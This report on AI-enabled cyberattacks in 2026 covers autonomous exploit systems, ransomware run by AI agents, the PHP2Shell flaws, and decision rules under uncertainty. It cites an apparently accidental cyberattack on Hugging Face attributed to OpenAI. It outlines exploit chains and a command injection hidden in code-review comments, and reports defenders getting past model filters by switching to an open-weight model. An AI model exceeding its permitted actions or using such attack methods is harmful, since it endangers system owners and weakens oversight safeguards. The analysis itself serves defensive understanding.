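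The evidence that AI has become better at finding flaws has since grown stronger. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, after several generations of earlier models had searched the browser. A fair comparison would give an older model the same harness, time and budget, but finding 81 serious flaws in such a thoroughly searched program is hard to explain by effort alone.

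### What investigators have caught attackers doing

GAO's November assessment describes two cases from 2026 in which attackers used AI in different ways. In one, in February, several commercial AI services let a person with little skill run a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords. The attacker got in with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. Multi-factor authentication, a basic precaution that asks for a second proof of identity, would have stopped the attack, but the victims had not turned it on.

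In June, investigators found a laboratory for malware, or malicious software. Its owner had set several AI agents to read security research for new techniques, test them against various security products, and report what worked. This case is more worrying because the attackers could improve their malware before any victim saw it. GAO took both cases from industry reporting, much of which comes from companies that sell security products.

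Other reports from the year show AI doing a growing share of the work. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It was the first that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a tool for administering computer systems, and Fortune (2026) reports that Google disrupted the operation before it did any damage. In July, the security company Sysdig described an AI agent that carried out an entire ransomware attack, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. When its exploit needed changing, the agent rewrote it in 31 seconds.

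In another case from the spring, an attacker gave instructions to a coding chatbot and, within six hours, had planned and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, a free penetration-testing tool run by AI agents, since at least August. Their targets included banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies.

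Investigators mostly see careless attackers. Google learned of two notable systems in 2026 because their operators had left servers open to the internet. A careful group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines would leave much less evidence, so the public record probably understates how many attackers use AI. It could still overstate how much AI helps them, since someone with a stolen password may not need a capable model to use it.

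### The first fully automated attack?

In November, Digi24, following The Telegraph, reported that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out the world's first fully automated cyberattack. The claim goes back to a quarterly report that Google's threat analysts published on 16 November. Two months earlier, the same analysts had said they had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

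Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an exposed server that held a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several language models. When the maker of a popular web application announces a patch, exploit_agent compares the old and new code to work out what the patch fixed. It then drafts an exploit for the old version and runs it, without human involvement between these steps. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for keeping control of a hacked website. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Comments the operator had written were in Russian, and one called the system a "pilot".

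NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not name the operator or the victims, say how many organisations were affected, or establish that an exploit written by the system had produced the stolen data. The article also notes that the system targeted flaws that already had patches, so it threatened only people who had not installed them.

Google's evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the headlines. Somebody automated the whole path from a new patch to a launched attack, but how often the attacks worked is unknown. Google also had a commercial interest in the finding, and its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* goes straight from the finding to the company's own defence service. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, was more restrained in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without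 human help*, saying that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale.

### Why the figures on harm disagree

If AI is making attacks faster and cheaper, the damage should eventually appear in the statistics. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026), published in Newsweek, collects the main figures, and they show no consistent trend.

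| What the figure counts | 2026 | Compared with 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws | 246 by 30 September | 245 in the whole year | Counts flaws, however many attacks used each one |
| Organisations named on ransomware gangs' websites | 7,561 in nine months | Up about 40% | Leaves out most victims who paid |
| Attempted attacks per organisation per week | 2,550 in October | Up 32% | Includes automated scans that came to nothing |
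| Separate data breaches in US public records | 1,969 in six months | Down about 10% | Only 21 states publish the reports they receive |

If the catalogue of exploited flaws kept growing at the pace of the first nine months of 2026, it would gain about 330 entries that year, a third more than in 2025. But a flaw enters the catalogue only after someone notices an attack that uses it, so better detection raises the total. Suppose that hackers break into 1,000 companies a year, and the share of victims who notice rises from 50% to 65%. Known break-ins would rise 30%, from 500 to 650, with no increase in attacks. More flaws are also known than before. Digi24 reports that the main US database recorded more than 11,000 critical flaws in 2026, up from 3,365 the year before, though many of these may never be used in an attack.

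Disclosure rules affect the count of breaches more. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, the non-profit organisation that compiles it, relies on notices that companies send to state and federal authorities. Whether the law requires a notice depends on where the company operates and what kind of data it lost, and small incidents often go unrecorded. A fall of 10% could therefore mean fewer breaches or only fewer published notices. The organisation also could not identify the cause of about one breach in three.

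A single missing or doubtful record can also outweigh all the others. In April, hackers broke into Canvas, an education platform that serves more than 8,000 institutions. Just 15 public filings cover the attack, and they confirm that it affected about 18,400 people, but the attackers claimed 275 million. That unverified figure accounts for nearly 80% of all the personal records counted as exposed in the first half of the year, so the national total depends mostly on whether one accepts it.

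Ransomware gives the best evidence of a real increase. The insurer Travelers, which reported the 40% rise, compared the same kind of data in both years, and the security company Forescout separately counted 25% more attacks in the first half of 2026. The gangs generally name victims who refuse to pay, so part of the rise could come from more victims refusing, though refusals would have had to increase greatly to explain all of it.

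Ransomware and attacks on software flaws have probably increased, and AI has probably contributed, but no data series isolates its effect. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more activity by attackers using AI in 2025, but some of them would have attacked without it. Andrew Burger of Blue Lantern Security called 2026 "a bad year, but not necessarily a more sophisticated one", and pointed to a breach at the football body FIFA in which someone had apparently posed as an employee. AI could still have been involved in that breach, since it can write a convincing message or imitate a voice.

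### From more attacks to more losses

A simple calculation helps to explain why a rise in attacks may or may not mean a rise in harm:

expected loss = number of attempts × share that succeed × average loss per success

Suppose that the companies in some industry face 1,000 attempts a year, that 1% succeed, and that each success costs £2 million. The expected loss is £20 million. These figures are invented, as are the two ways in which they might change:

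- **Attackers pull ahead.** AI doubles the attempts to 2,000 and raises the success rate to 1.5%. There are now 30 successful attacks, which cost £60 million.
- **Defenders keep up.** Attempts double to 2,000, but better defences cut the success rate to 0.5%. There are still 10 successful attacks, and the loss stays at £20 million.

A company that counted only attempts would see the same doubling in both cases, though one costs three times as much as the other, so the weekly number of attempted attacks is a poor measure of harm. The loss in the second case also excludes the cost of the better defences, so the industry is still worse off than before.

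The average can mislead as well. Ten successful attacks could cost £20 million in total because each cost £2 million, or because nine cost £200,000 each and the tenth cost £18.2 million. In the second case, a year without the large attack would bring losses of only £1.8 million, and the industry would look eleven times safer than it was. Losses from hacking are uneven in this way, so one year's total is a poor guide to the next.

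The three factors can also affect each other. If AI makes attacks cheap, criminals may start to attack small firms that weren't worth attacking before. The number of attempts and victims would then rise, while the average loss would fall.

### The attacks and outages of autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, so many computer systems failed in quick succession that people in the industry began to speak of "Black October". Some of these failures were certainly attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, hackers reset refrigeration systems in European supermarkets, in some cases to as high as 50°C, ruining the food. The first wave affected 700 sites in France, whose government blamed Iranian groups. Thieves also took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft of its kind so far. They spent months deceiving the company's engineers and used malware that exploited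 an unknown flaw. The FBI attributed the theft to a group linked to North Korea, and Binance said it had frozen $3 billion of the money.

AI reportedly played a part in at least one of the attacks. ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, suspended several cloud services on 17 October after intruders got into Microsoft accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* links the case to Microsoft's finding that a Chinese state group had used AI to get in.

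Other failures did not involve an attacker. An outage at Microsoft in November forced some British hospitals to use pen and paper, and the company blamed a faulty patch. Upgrades to outdated systems caused outages at American airports and in a secure communications system at the US National Security Agency. After researchers disclosed the PHP2Shell flaws in October, many organisations, including government bodies, took their websites offline as a precaution. The causes of some failures were still unclear in late November. Britain's welfare department had to shut down its online benefits and pensions services that month, and investigators had not yet established why.

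Many people suspected a single coordinated campaign. The US senator Josh Hawley said that if all this was a coincidence, it was the biggest in the history of the world. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, replied that the events were unconnected, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said he saw no sign of a coordinated attack. Officials have reasons to calm the public, so their denials don't settle the matter. But nobody has published evidence of a campaign, such as shared tools or servers. Governments have attributed attacks to different countries, and the motives seem to differ too, since one group wanted money and another wanted to spoil food. Once people have a name for a run of failures, they also add outages to it that they would otherwise have ignored.

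AI helped researchers find thousands of serious software flaws, and companies hurried to fix them. Microsoft was issuing four times as many fixes a week as before. Every patch has some chance of breaking something, so a rush of patches causes more outages even without an attacker. According to Digi24, nobody had attributed any of the major outages solely to malicious AI, while the large number of newly found flaws had been more disruptive. Some of the harm from AI's hacking ability may therefore come from defenders' efforts to protect themselves, and breach statistics would not include that harm.

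### The forecast of "months"

On 22 June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They did not say what would count as a transformation or how likely it was. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interpreted this to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available to the public within the year, and noted that the agencies cited no secret sources.

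The warning has held up well as a forecast of what the best models could do. As of June, no model had publicly beaten a hardened network like Zero Energy, but two had by December. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its scale, and it gave GPT-6 Cyber that rating in November. The change in Google's assessment between September and November shows that attackers moved in the same direction.

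The forecast of broad availability has come only partly true. By December, the public could use very capable models, but only with safeguards and monitoring. Open-weight models have neither, but the best of them still trailed the frontier. AISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, was four to seven months behind, but warned that such gaps could not be used to predict when open models would match Mythos Preview's sudden gains. In October, the security company Hacktron gave five models a working PHP2Shell exploit and asked them to adapt it to a new target. Hacktron's *php2shell* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded and three open-weight models failed. This was one task set by one company, but it suggests that the strongest abilities were not yet available to the public without supervision.

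The agencies did not forecast how much damage would follow, so the conflicting statistics neither confirm nor refute what they said. This vagueness is less of a problem because most of their recommendations, such as faster patching and stronger logins, were already good advice. In November, Google's analysts made a forecast that will be easier to check. They said they expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, or between February and May 2027. Checking it will still require agreement on what counts as sophisticated.

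## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws in software, but attackers have less to do afterwards. A criminal with a working exploit can use it within the hour. Defenders still have to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine, and AI has so far done much less to speed up that work. For now, attackers probably have the advantage wherever defenders are slow to patch. That could change, because defenders can also use AI to remove flaws before they release software.

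### From discovery to repair

To repair a flaw, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real, write a patch, test the patch, and install it on every machine that runs the software.

AI helps both attackers and defenders find security flaws faster, since both search for them in much the same way. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats* (Witts, 2026) reports a talk by Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said government teams were using AI to discover flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

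Confirming flaws burdens defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, but a program's maintainers have to sort through every report. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, Claude Mythos Preview searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and listed 23,019 possible flaws. Aspen Digital reports that by 22 May 2026 reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of them as real and serious. Anthropic had passed about 530 of these to maintainers, who had patched 75. The programme was only about six weeks old, so more fixes were probably on the way, but several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

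Only defenders have to write and test patches. AI can draft a patch, but someone must still check that it doesn't break other programs that relied on the old behaviour. Attackers can also use the patch to find the flaw it fixes.

Installing a patch is often the slowest step because it depends on so many people. One team can write the patch, but each owner has to install it, often at a time when a restart won't interrupt anything important. Some owners must wait for a supplier, and others don't know they have the software. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws has risen from 32 days to 43. Attackers now exploit flaws an average of less than a day after disclosure, according to the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker. That average excludes the many flaws that attackers never exploit.

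*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) compared the use of AI at each step of attack and defence, grading each step on a four-point scale from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use in the real world. It found that defenders were using AI to detect threats, but not widely to sort and repair flaws, and that AI had influenced defence less than attack overall. It also found that most AI attacks on software were still research demonstrations, which is no longer true, though its finding about repair has stayed more accurate.

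### The exposure window

For any one system, the danger depends on the gap between the exploit and the patch. The exposure window measures this gap:

exposure window = day the system is patched − day an exploit exists (or zero, if the patch comes first)

The table shows some illustrative cases, counting from the day someone discovers the flaw.

| Case | Exploit exists | System patched | Exposure window |
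|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Day 20 | Day 30 | 10 days |
| Only attackers get faster | Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 days |
| Defenders catch up | Day 1 | Day 11 | 10 days |
| Defenders write patches faster but install them as slowly as before | Day 1 | Day 21 | 20 days |
| Both sides become ten times faster | Day 2 | Day 3 | 1 day |

When attackers save 19 days, defenders also have to save 19 days, and so patch by day 11, to be no worse off. Suppose the original 30 days were 10 to confirm the flaw and prepare the patch and 20 to install it. If AI cuts the first part to one day, the owner still finishes on day 21 and has a window of 20 days, twice the original. However, defenders can benefit when both sides work faster, because if everything takes a tenth of the time, the window also shrinks to a tenth.

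The window measures only how long a system is open to attack, and many systems stay open for a long time without being harmed. In a large organisation, each machine has its own window, and an intruder may need only the machine that goes unprotected longest.

### Why defenders might win

Defenders own the code, so they can look for flaws first. A software company can run the best available model on a program before release, while attackers have no copy to examine, and fix the flaws it finds for all future customers at once. If a program has a limited number of flaws, each fix leaves fewer for attackers to find.

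Developers can also remove whole classes of flaw. Some programming languages automatically check that data fits into the space reserved for it, which prevents the kind of overflow that has caused many serious break-ins. Rewriting old programs in such languages used to be too expensive for most owners, but AI that writes code well could make it much cheaper. Other protections, such as the standard defences that stopped most of Mythos Preview's exploits in ExploitGym, work even against flaws that nobody has found yet.

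Defenders also know more about their own systems than attackers do. They have the network plans, the activity records and permission to test everything. In a two-week exercise described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI staff had frontier models look for faulty settings in the institute's own research platform, which an outsider would first have had to break into. Aspen Digital adds that defenders have more people and computing power than attackers, but cautions that neither helps without staff who know how to use them.

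### Why attackers might win

An attacker needs only one gap. A company that patches 99% of its 1,000 computers still leaves ten open, and an attacker who breaks into one may be able to reach the rest. Attackers can also tolerate more failures. An exploit that works one time in ten is useful to a criminal with 200 targets, but no hospital would install a patch that crashed its computers one time in ten. AI makes many mistakes, so it is easier to use where failure matters less.

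Some old systems can't be patched because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them or has gone out of business. Replacing the controls of a water plant may take years. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a July 2026 report from a Washington research institute, raises particular concern about local utilities, small businesses and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Better models don't help them much if they have no money or staff to act on the results.

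Attackers can also adopt a new model on the day of its release without asking permission, while a bank has to consider confidentiality, contracts and the chance that an AI agent will damage something. The supply of software flaws may not run out, since companies keep adding new code and AI now writes much of it. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10% of its coding work.

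Guo and colleagues considered how attackers and defenders differ, what abilities they share, and the economics of attack and defence. They concluded that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, but that a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage. Both sides can use AI to find flaws, so much depends on whether defenders can also repair them faster.

### PHP2Shell: two flaws in much of the web

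In October 2026, these arguments were tested by two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language used by around 70% of websites. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) warned that the flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and that every PHP installation serving web requests was at risk. In the first flaw, PHP runs out of memory while preparing a request, skips to cleaning up, and treats the half-finished data as complete. A carefully built request can use this to make PHP run the attacker's commands. In the second, a request picks up data left over from an earlier one.

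PHP's developers had noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない*, a Japanese account, explains that nobody had yet shown how to exploit it and the proposed fixes might have broken existing programs. The developers could not agree on a fix, and the work stalled.

AI-assisted audits made the problem urgent. The security company Calif began one on 30 July 2026 and on 11 August reported a way to run code remotely. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and Wiz, another company, reported a further route on 24 August. A human at Calif still decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004, according to Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. But if three teams could find the problem within two weeks of each other, a capable attacker could probably have found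 it too.

The patch came out on 21 October, ten weeks after the first report. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* notes that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Since July, PHP's security team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI had made reports easier to produce but had not increased the number of people available to check them.

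The secret then leaked shortly before the release. According to Fastly's *PHP2Shell* timeline, the flaws' reference numbers were circulating online by the afternoon of 20 October. That evening Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and people copied it before the company could delete it. The next morning Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance, released patched software more than six hours early, which gave attackers something to study. Tools named after the flaws were already scanning the internet.

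The NCSC advised organisations to take their systems offline if they couldn't patch them. London's Metropolitan Police, several Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia took at least some of their sites offline. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

Repair time depended heavily on the owner. Webglobe, a Czech hosting company, told Lupa.cz in *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* that it had updated the supported versions of PHP on its 1,200 servers in about three hours. But the regular releases covered only four versions, and the company had to write its own fixes for the oldest ones, which took until the end of the next day. Webglobe's account of its own work is flattering, though it also mentions overloaded download sites and websites that went down during restarts.

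Most owners were slower. On 23 October, more than 34.4 million installations were still vulnerable, according to figures from the scanning company Censys cited in Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported on 19 November that the flaws had exposed over 50 million servers and that more than half remained unpatched. If the two counts are comparable, owners patched about a third of the servers within two days but had not patched half after four weeks. Both counts are rough because PHP's version numbers did not reliably show whether the fix had been applied.

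### How widely did attackers exploit PHP2Shell?

Reports disagree partly because the evidence changed within days, and partly because some count attempts while others count break-ins.

Amazon later found an attempt from 17 October, four days before the patch, but the French site Clubic reports that the tools involved seemed unable to succeed. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had recorded millions of attempts. Many such requests were harmless checks by defenders and researchers. About a third of the traffic that Fastly examined was labelled defensive, though attackers can easily add that label. Webglobe received thousands of requests and found none that matched the known method of attack.

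The first confirmed successes came on 24 October, on three decoy servers that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had set up to attract attackers. The intruders made PHP run out of memory, recovered some of its internal data, used it to work out where a function was stored, and sent a second request that ran a command. Karimi had configured the servers to make this easier, so the result showed the attack was possible but not how well it would work on other servers.

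On 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. The security company Palo Alto Networks had just withdrawn its claim that the flaws were connected to an attack on a European government agency.

Break-ins had already happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that suspected Chinese state hackers took over 25 Palo Alto Networks firewall and management servers on 23 and 24 October, two to three days after the patch. The security company Dream discovered the campaign, and Palo Alto Networks confirmed it on 29 October. The attackers used one server to get into the internal network of an organisation linked to the US government. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) also quotes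 the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who knew of a ransomware group using the flaws against the same kind of firewall.

The campaign shows why attackers can tolerate unreliable tools. The hackers had studied nine versions of the firewall's software in advance and exploited a separate Linux flaw to gain full control. Still, only about 10% of attempts succeeded, according to a Dream researcher quoted in Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*. That was enough because they had a list of 240 vulnerable devices. Dream also found signs that the hackers had used AI tools, including Claude Code and software set up to work with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but it is unknown how much time these tools saved.

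In mid-November, ITPro still counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins. In early December, Infosecurity Magazine referred to "widespread exploitation" in its review of the year. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked on 3 December whether the industry had overreacted. Attempts were extremely widespread, and confirmed successes were few but serious. Other break-ins probably went unnoticed. Japan's national response team warned that finding no traces of an intrusion did not prove there had been none.

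The emergency may have been real even though there were few break-ins. Some owners avoided an attack by patching their servers or taking them offline, and on 21 October nobody could know how hard it would be to build a reliable exploit. But millions of servers stayed vulnerable without a wave of successful attacks, so patching can't be the whole explanation. The exploit had to match the exact version and memory layout of its target, which probably protected many servers. This protection may not last. The head of the security company Trail of Bits said in October that his firm had built, but not released, a reliable exploit for ordinary servers.

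Servers were therefore exposed for different lengths of time. Webglobe's supported versions had a fix before the first known successful attack, so their exposure window was zero if measured from that attack. A server still unpatched on 19 November had been exposed for at least 26 days. If one counts Calif's own exploit, every server was exposed before the patch came out, but only to the risk that the researchers would misuse the exploit or let it leak. On 19 November, administrators also had a new regular update to install. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* reports that it fixed another 18 numbered vulnerabilities, several of them critical.

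### Britain's vulnerability pilots

The British government has tried using frontier models to find its own security flaws before attackers do. In the first of two pilots, teams from nine government organisations searched their published code in weekly sessions. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in AI usage fees, or about £32 each, not counting salaries. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

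One of these weaknesses was in an automated system supporting an important online service. An outsider could hide commands in a comment on a proposed code change, and the system would run them. An attacker might have used this to steal passwords or approve harmful changes.

The teams got the best results by giving models small, well-defined jobs. One team used six AI agents in sequence, each checking the previous agent's work, and a staff member then verified everything. One agent lowered the rating of a finding after discovering a backup protection. The centre concluded that this structure mattered more than the choice of model. The agents still reported possible flaws much faster than people could check them, and confirmed flaws had to join the ordinary repair queue.

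In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the two pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000 "potential" vulnerabilities, and that the government would extend the programme. Other protections had already made some of the first 407 harmless, so the number of fixed vulnerabilities that attackers could have used is smaller. Nobody has published how many of those older tools would have found.

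A criminal group could also afford to spend £13,000 on such a search, and the first pilot examined code that anyone can download. Unlike the criminals, the government could fix the flaws it found. The second phase extends to private code, which defenders also get to see before attackers do.

### When safeguards stop the defenders

Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate July's attack. The company explained that its staff had to give a model large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of exploit code, which the filters blocked (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

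Hugging Face complained that model providers' usage policies delayed its investigation of an attack, while the attacker followed no such policy. Its investigators had to switch to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Willison considers the incident the best argument yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't show that filters do more harm than good. OpenAI's filters also stopped GPT-5.5 from building exploits in ExploitGym, so removing them for everyone would help attackers too. One possible compromise is to give vetted defenders fuller access, though vetting is not much use unless it happens before an emergency. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to run its own model. A hospital in the same situation might have no one who knew how, which is why Aspen Digital recommends arranging access to a suitable model in advance.

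### The transition and the long run

Defenders could win in the long run but suffer badly for several years first, so the length of the transition matters as well as its outcome. As a made-up example, suppose hacking costs an economy £100 million a year. AI raises this to £160 million for five years, until better software and faster patching bring it down to £60 million. The transition costs an extra £300 million, which would take another seven and a half years to recover at a saving of £40 million a year.

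CSIS expects such a transition. It argues that AI could transform defence, but that organisations will face "severe vulnerability" until they have fully adopted the new tools, because attackers may move faster than existing procedures allow defenders to respond. It also notes that AI defences have had their best results in pilots and controlled settings, and Britain's programme fits that description.

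Defenders with early access to the best models have a limited head start. Open-weight models catch up within months. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and found that it had since narrowed. Slow patching can quickly use up that time. In the case of PHP2Shell, more than half of the affected servers were still unpatched on 19 November, 100 days after Calif's report, even though the flaws were well known by then and the patch was free. Most flaws get far less attention, and the owners of the oldest systems may never receive a patch.

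## How can one choose preparations without reliable probabilities?

Planners can often choose sensible preparations without knowing how likely each danger is. They can compare how each option would turn out in several possible futures, then work out how wrong their estimates would have to be for a different option to be better. Economists, statisticians and lawyers have proposed several rules for making this comparison, which sometimes lead to different choices from the same figures.

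### Risk and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) distinguished "risk" from "uncertainty", which people often confuse. Under risk, people know how often each outcome occurs across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past records. Under uncertainty they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. A fire insurer with records of a million houses faces risk, and can use the premiums from the other houses to pay for the few that burn. A hospital trying to predict what AI will allow criminals to do in 2028 faces uncertainty, because it has no records of similar years.

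People can state a probability even when it is too unreliable to act on. *‘We simply do not know’*, an article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could estimate the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the estimate. In less extreme cases, experts might agree only that the chance of a disaster lies between 10% and 20%, which is still much better than having no limits at all. In the worst case, which the article calls ignorance, people don't even know what kinds of harm to expect.

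Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use the term "deep uncertainty" when analysts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, how the main forces affect one another, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, 2003). Hacking with AI easily meets this definition, since even the statistics on past attacks conflict.

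### A hospital network with three options

Suppose a hospital network must decide how to prepare for AI-enabled attacks over the next few years. It can do nothing new, carry out basic hardening (faster patching, stronger logins and offline backups), or rebuild its computer systems completely. The table gives the total cost of each option, spending plus losses, in millions of pounds. All the figures are invented.

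| Option | Mild attacks | Rising attacks | Severe attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing new | 5 | 60 | 400 |
| Basic hardening and offline backups | 12 | 30 | 130 |
| Full rebuild | 61 | 68 | 100 |

Each option is the cheapest in one column, so the hospital needs some way to weigh the columns against each other.

### Expected value

The usual way to choose is to multiply each option's cost in each scenario by that scenario's probability, add the results for each option, and pick the option with the lowest total. If the chances of mild, rising and severe attacks are 70%, 25% and 5%, doing nothing has an expected cost of £38.5m (0.70 × 5 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.05 × 400). The expected cost is £22.4m for basic hardening and £64.7m for the rebuild, so the hospital should choose basic hardening.

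This rule suits an organisation that makes many similar decisions, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Its main weakness is that it needs the probabilities. If the chances were 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%, doing nothing would be the cheapest option, at £7.8m against £12.9m for hardening. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) accepted that minimising the average loss was a good solution for someone who knew the probabilities, but observed that in many problems people don't know them or can't assume they exist.

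If a planner treats all the scenarios as equally likely, the best choice depends on how the planner divides up the future. With the original three scenarios, hardening has the lowest expected cost, £57.3m. If the planner splits "severe attacks" into ransomware, theft and sabotage, with the same costs for each, three of the five equally likely scenarios are severe. The split adds no information about hackers, but it makes the rebuild slightly cheaper than hardening, at £85.8m against £86.4m.

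### The precautionary principle

Environmental law often relies on the precautionary principle, which has milder and stronger forms. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The stronger Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead with the activity.

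Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle can't guide anyone because it forbids risky courses of action, and nearly every course, including inaction, creates some risk. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they feel the losses a new technology might bring more keenly than the benefits they would miss without it, and they tend to assume that nature is safe.

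A strict principle rules out all three of the hospital's options, but the hospital has to take one of them. Doing nothing leaves patients exposed to attacks. A rebuild could interrupt their care while staff move records to the new systems, and it uses money that could pay for nurses. Even hardening could lock a doctor out at a bad moment.

Defenders of precaution can reply that they don't need the strict version. The Rio wording forbids nothing, and Sunstein agrees that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster can make sense, much like buying insurance. That is fair, but the mild version gives little help in deciding how much to spend. It would support hardening and might also support the rebuild. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner more ambitiously defends strong precaution, but only in cases where it is reasonable to plan for the worst.

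### The best worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Wald studied a version of it and thought it generally reasonable when the probabilities are unknown. The hospital's worst costs are £400m if it does nothing, £130m if it hardens and £100m if it rebuilds, so under this rule it rebuilds.

But the rule ignores everything else. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage imagines a person who suspects that a ladder is defective. A new ladder costs little and a fall would hurt a lot, so a person following the rule throws the old ladder away, however strongly tests suggest that it is sound. Similarly, the hospital would pay for the rebuild even if every expert put the chance of severe attacks at one in a thousand. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, also finds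 that the rule is often too conservative.

*‘We simply do not know’* sets out three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls, which Gardiner uses to answer this question. Planning for the worst is reasonable when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could lead to results that one can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. The hospital has no reliable probabilities, but it probably cares a good deal about the £49m it would save by hardening instead of rebuilding if attacks stayed mild. Whether it meets the third condition depends on its finances. The rebuild is much easier to defend if a cost of £130m would close the hospital and a cost of £100m would not.

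Lawfare has published an argument that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for this approach, because policymakers would otherwise have to wait until they could measure its costs and benefits. Sunstein later objected that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Both points have some force, and their relative weight depends on the precaution being considered. Rawls's conditions fit refusing to explain how to make nerve gas, which barely affects honest users, far better than they fit banning models that can find software flaws.

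### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost in the same scenario. If attacks are mild, for example, the rebuild costs £61m when doing nothing would have cost £5m, so the rebuild's regret is £56m. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if mild | Regret if rising | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
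|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing new | 0 | 30 | 300 | 300 |
| Basic hardening and offline backups | 7 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Full rebuild | 56 | 38 | 0 | 56 |

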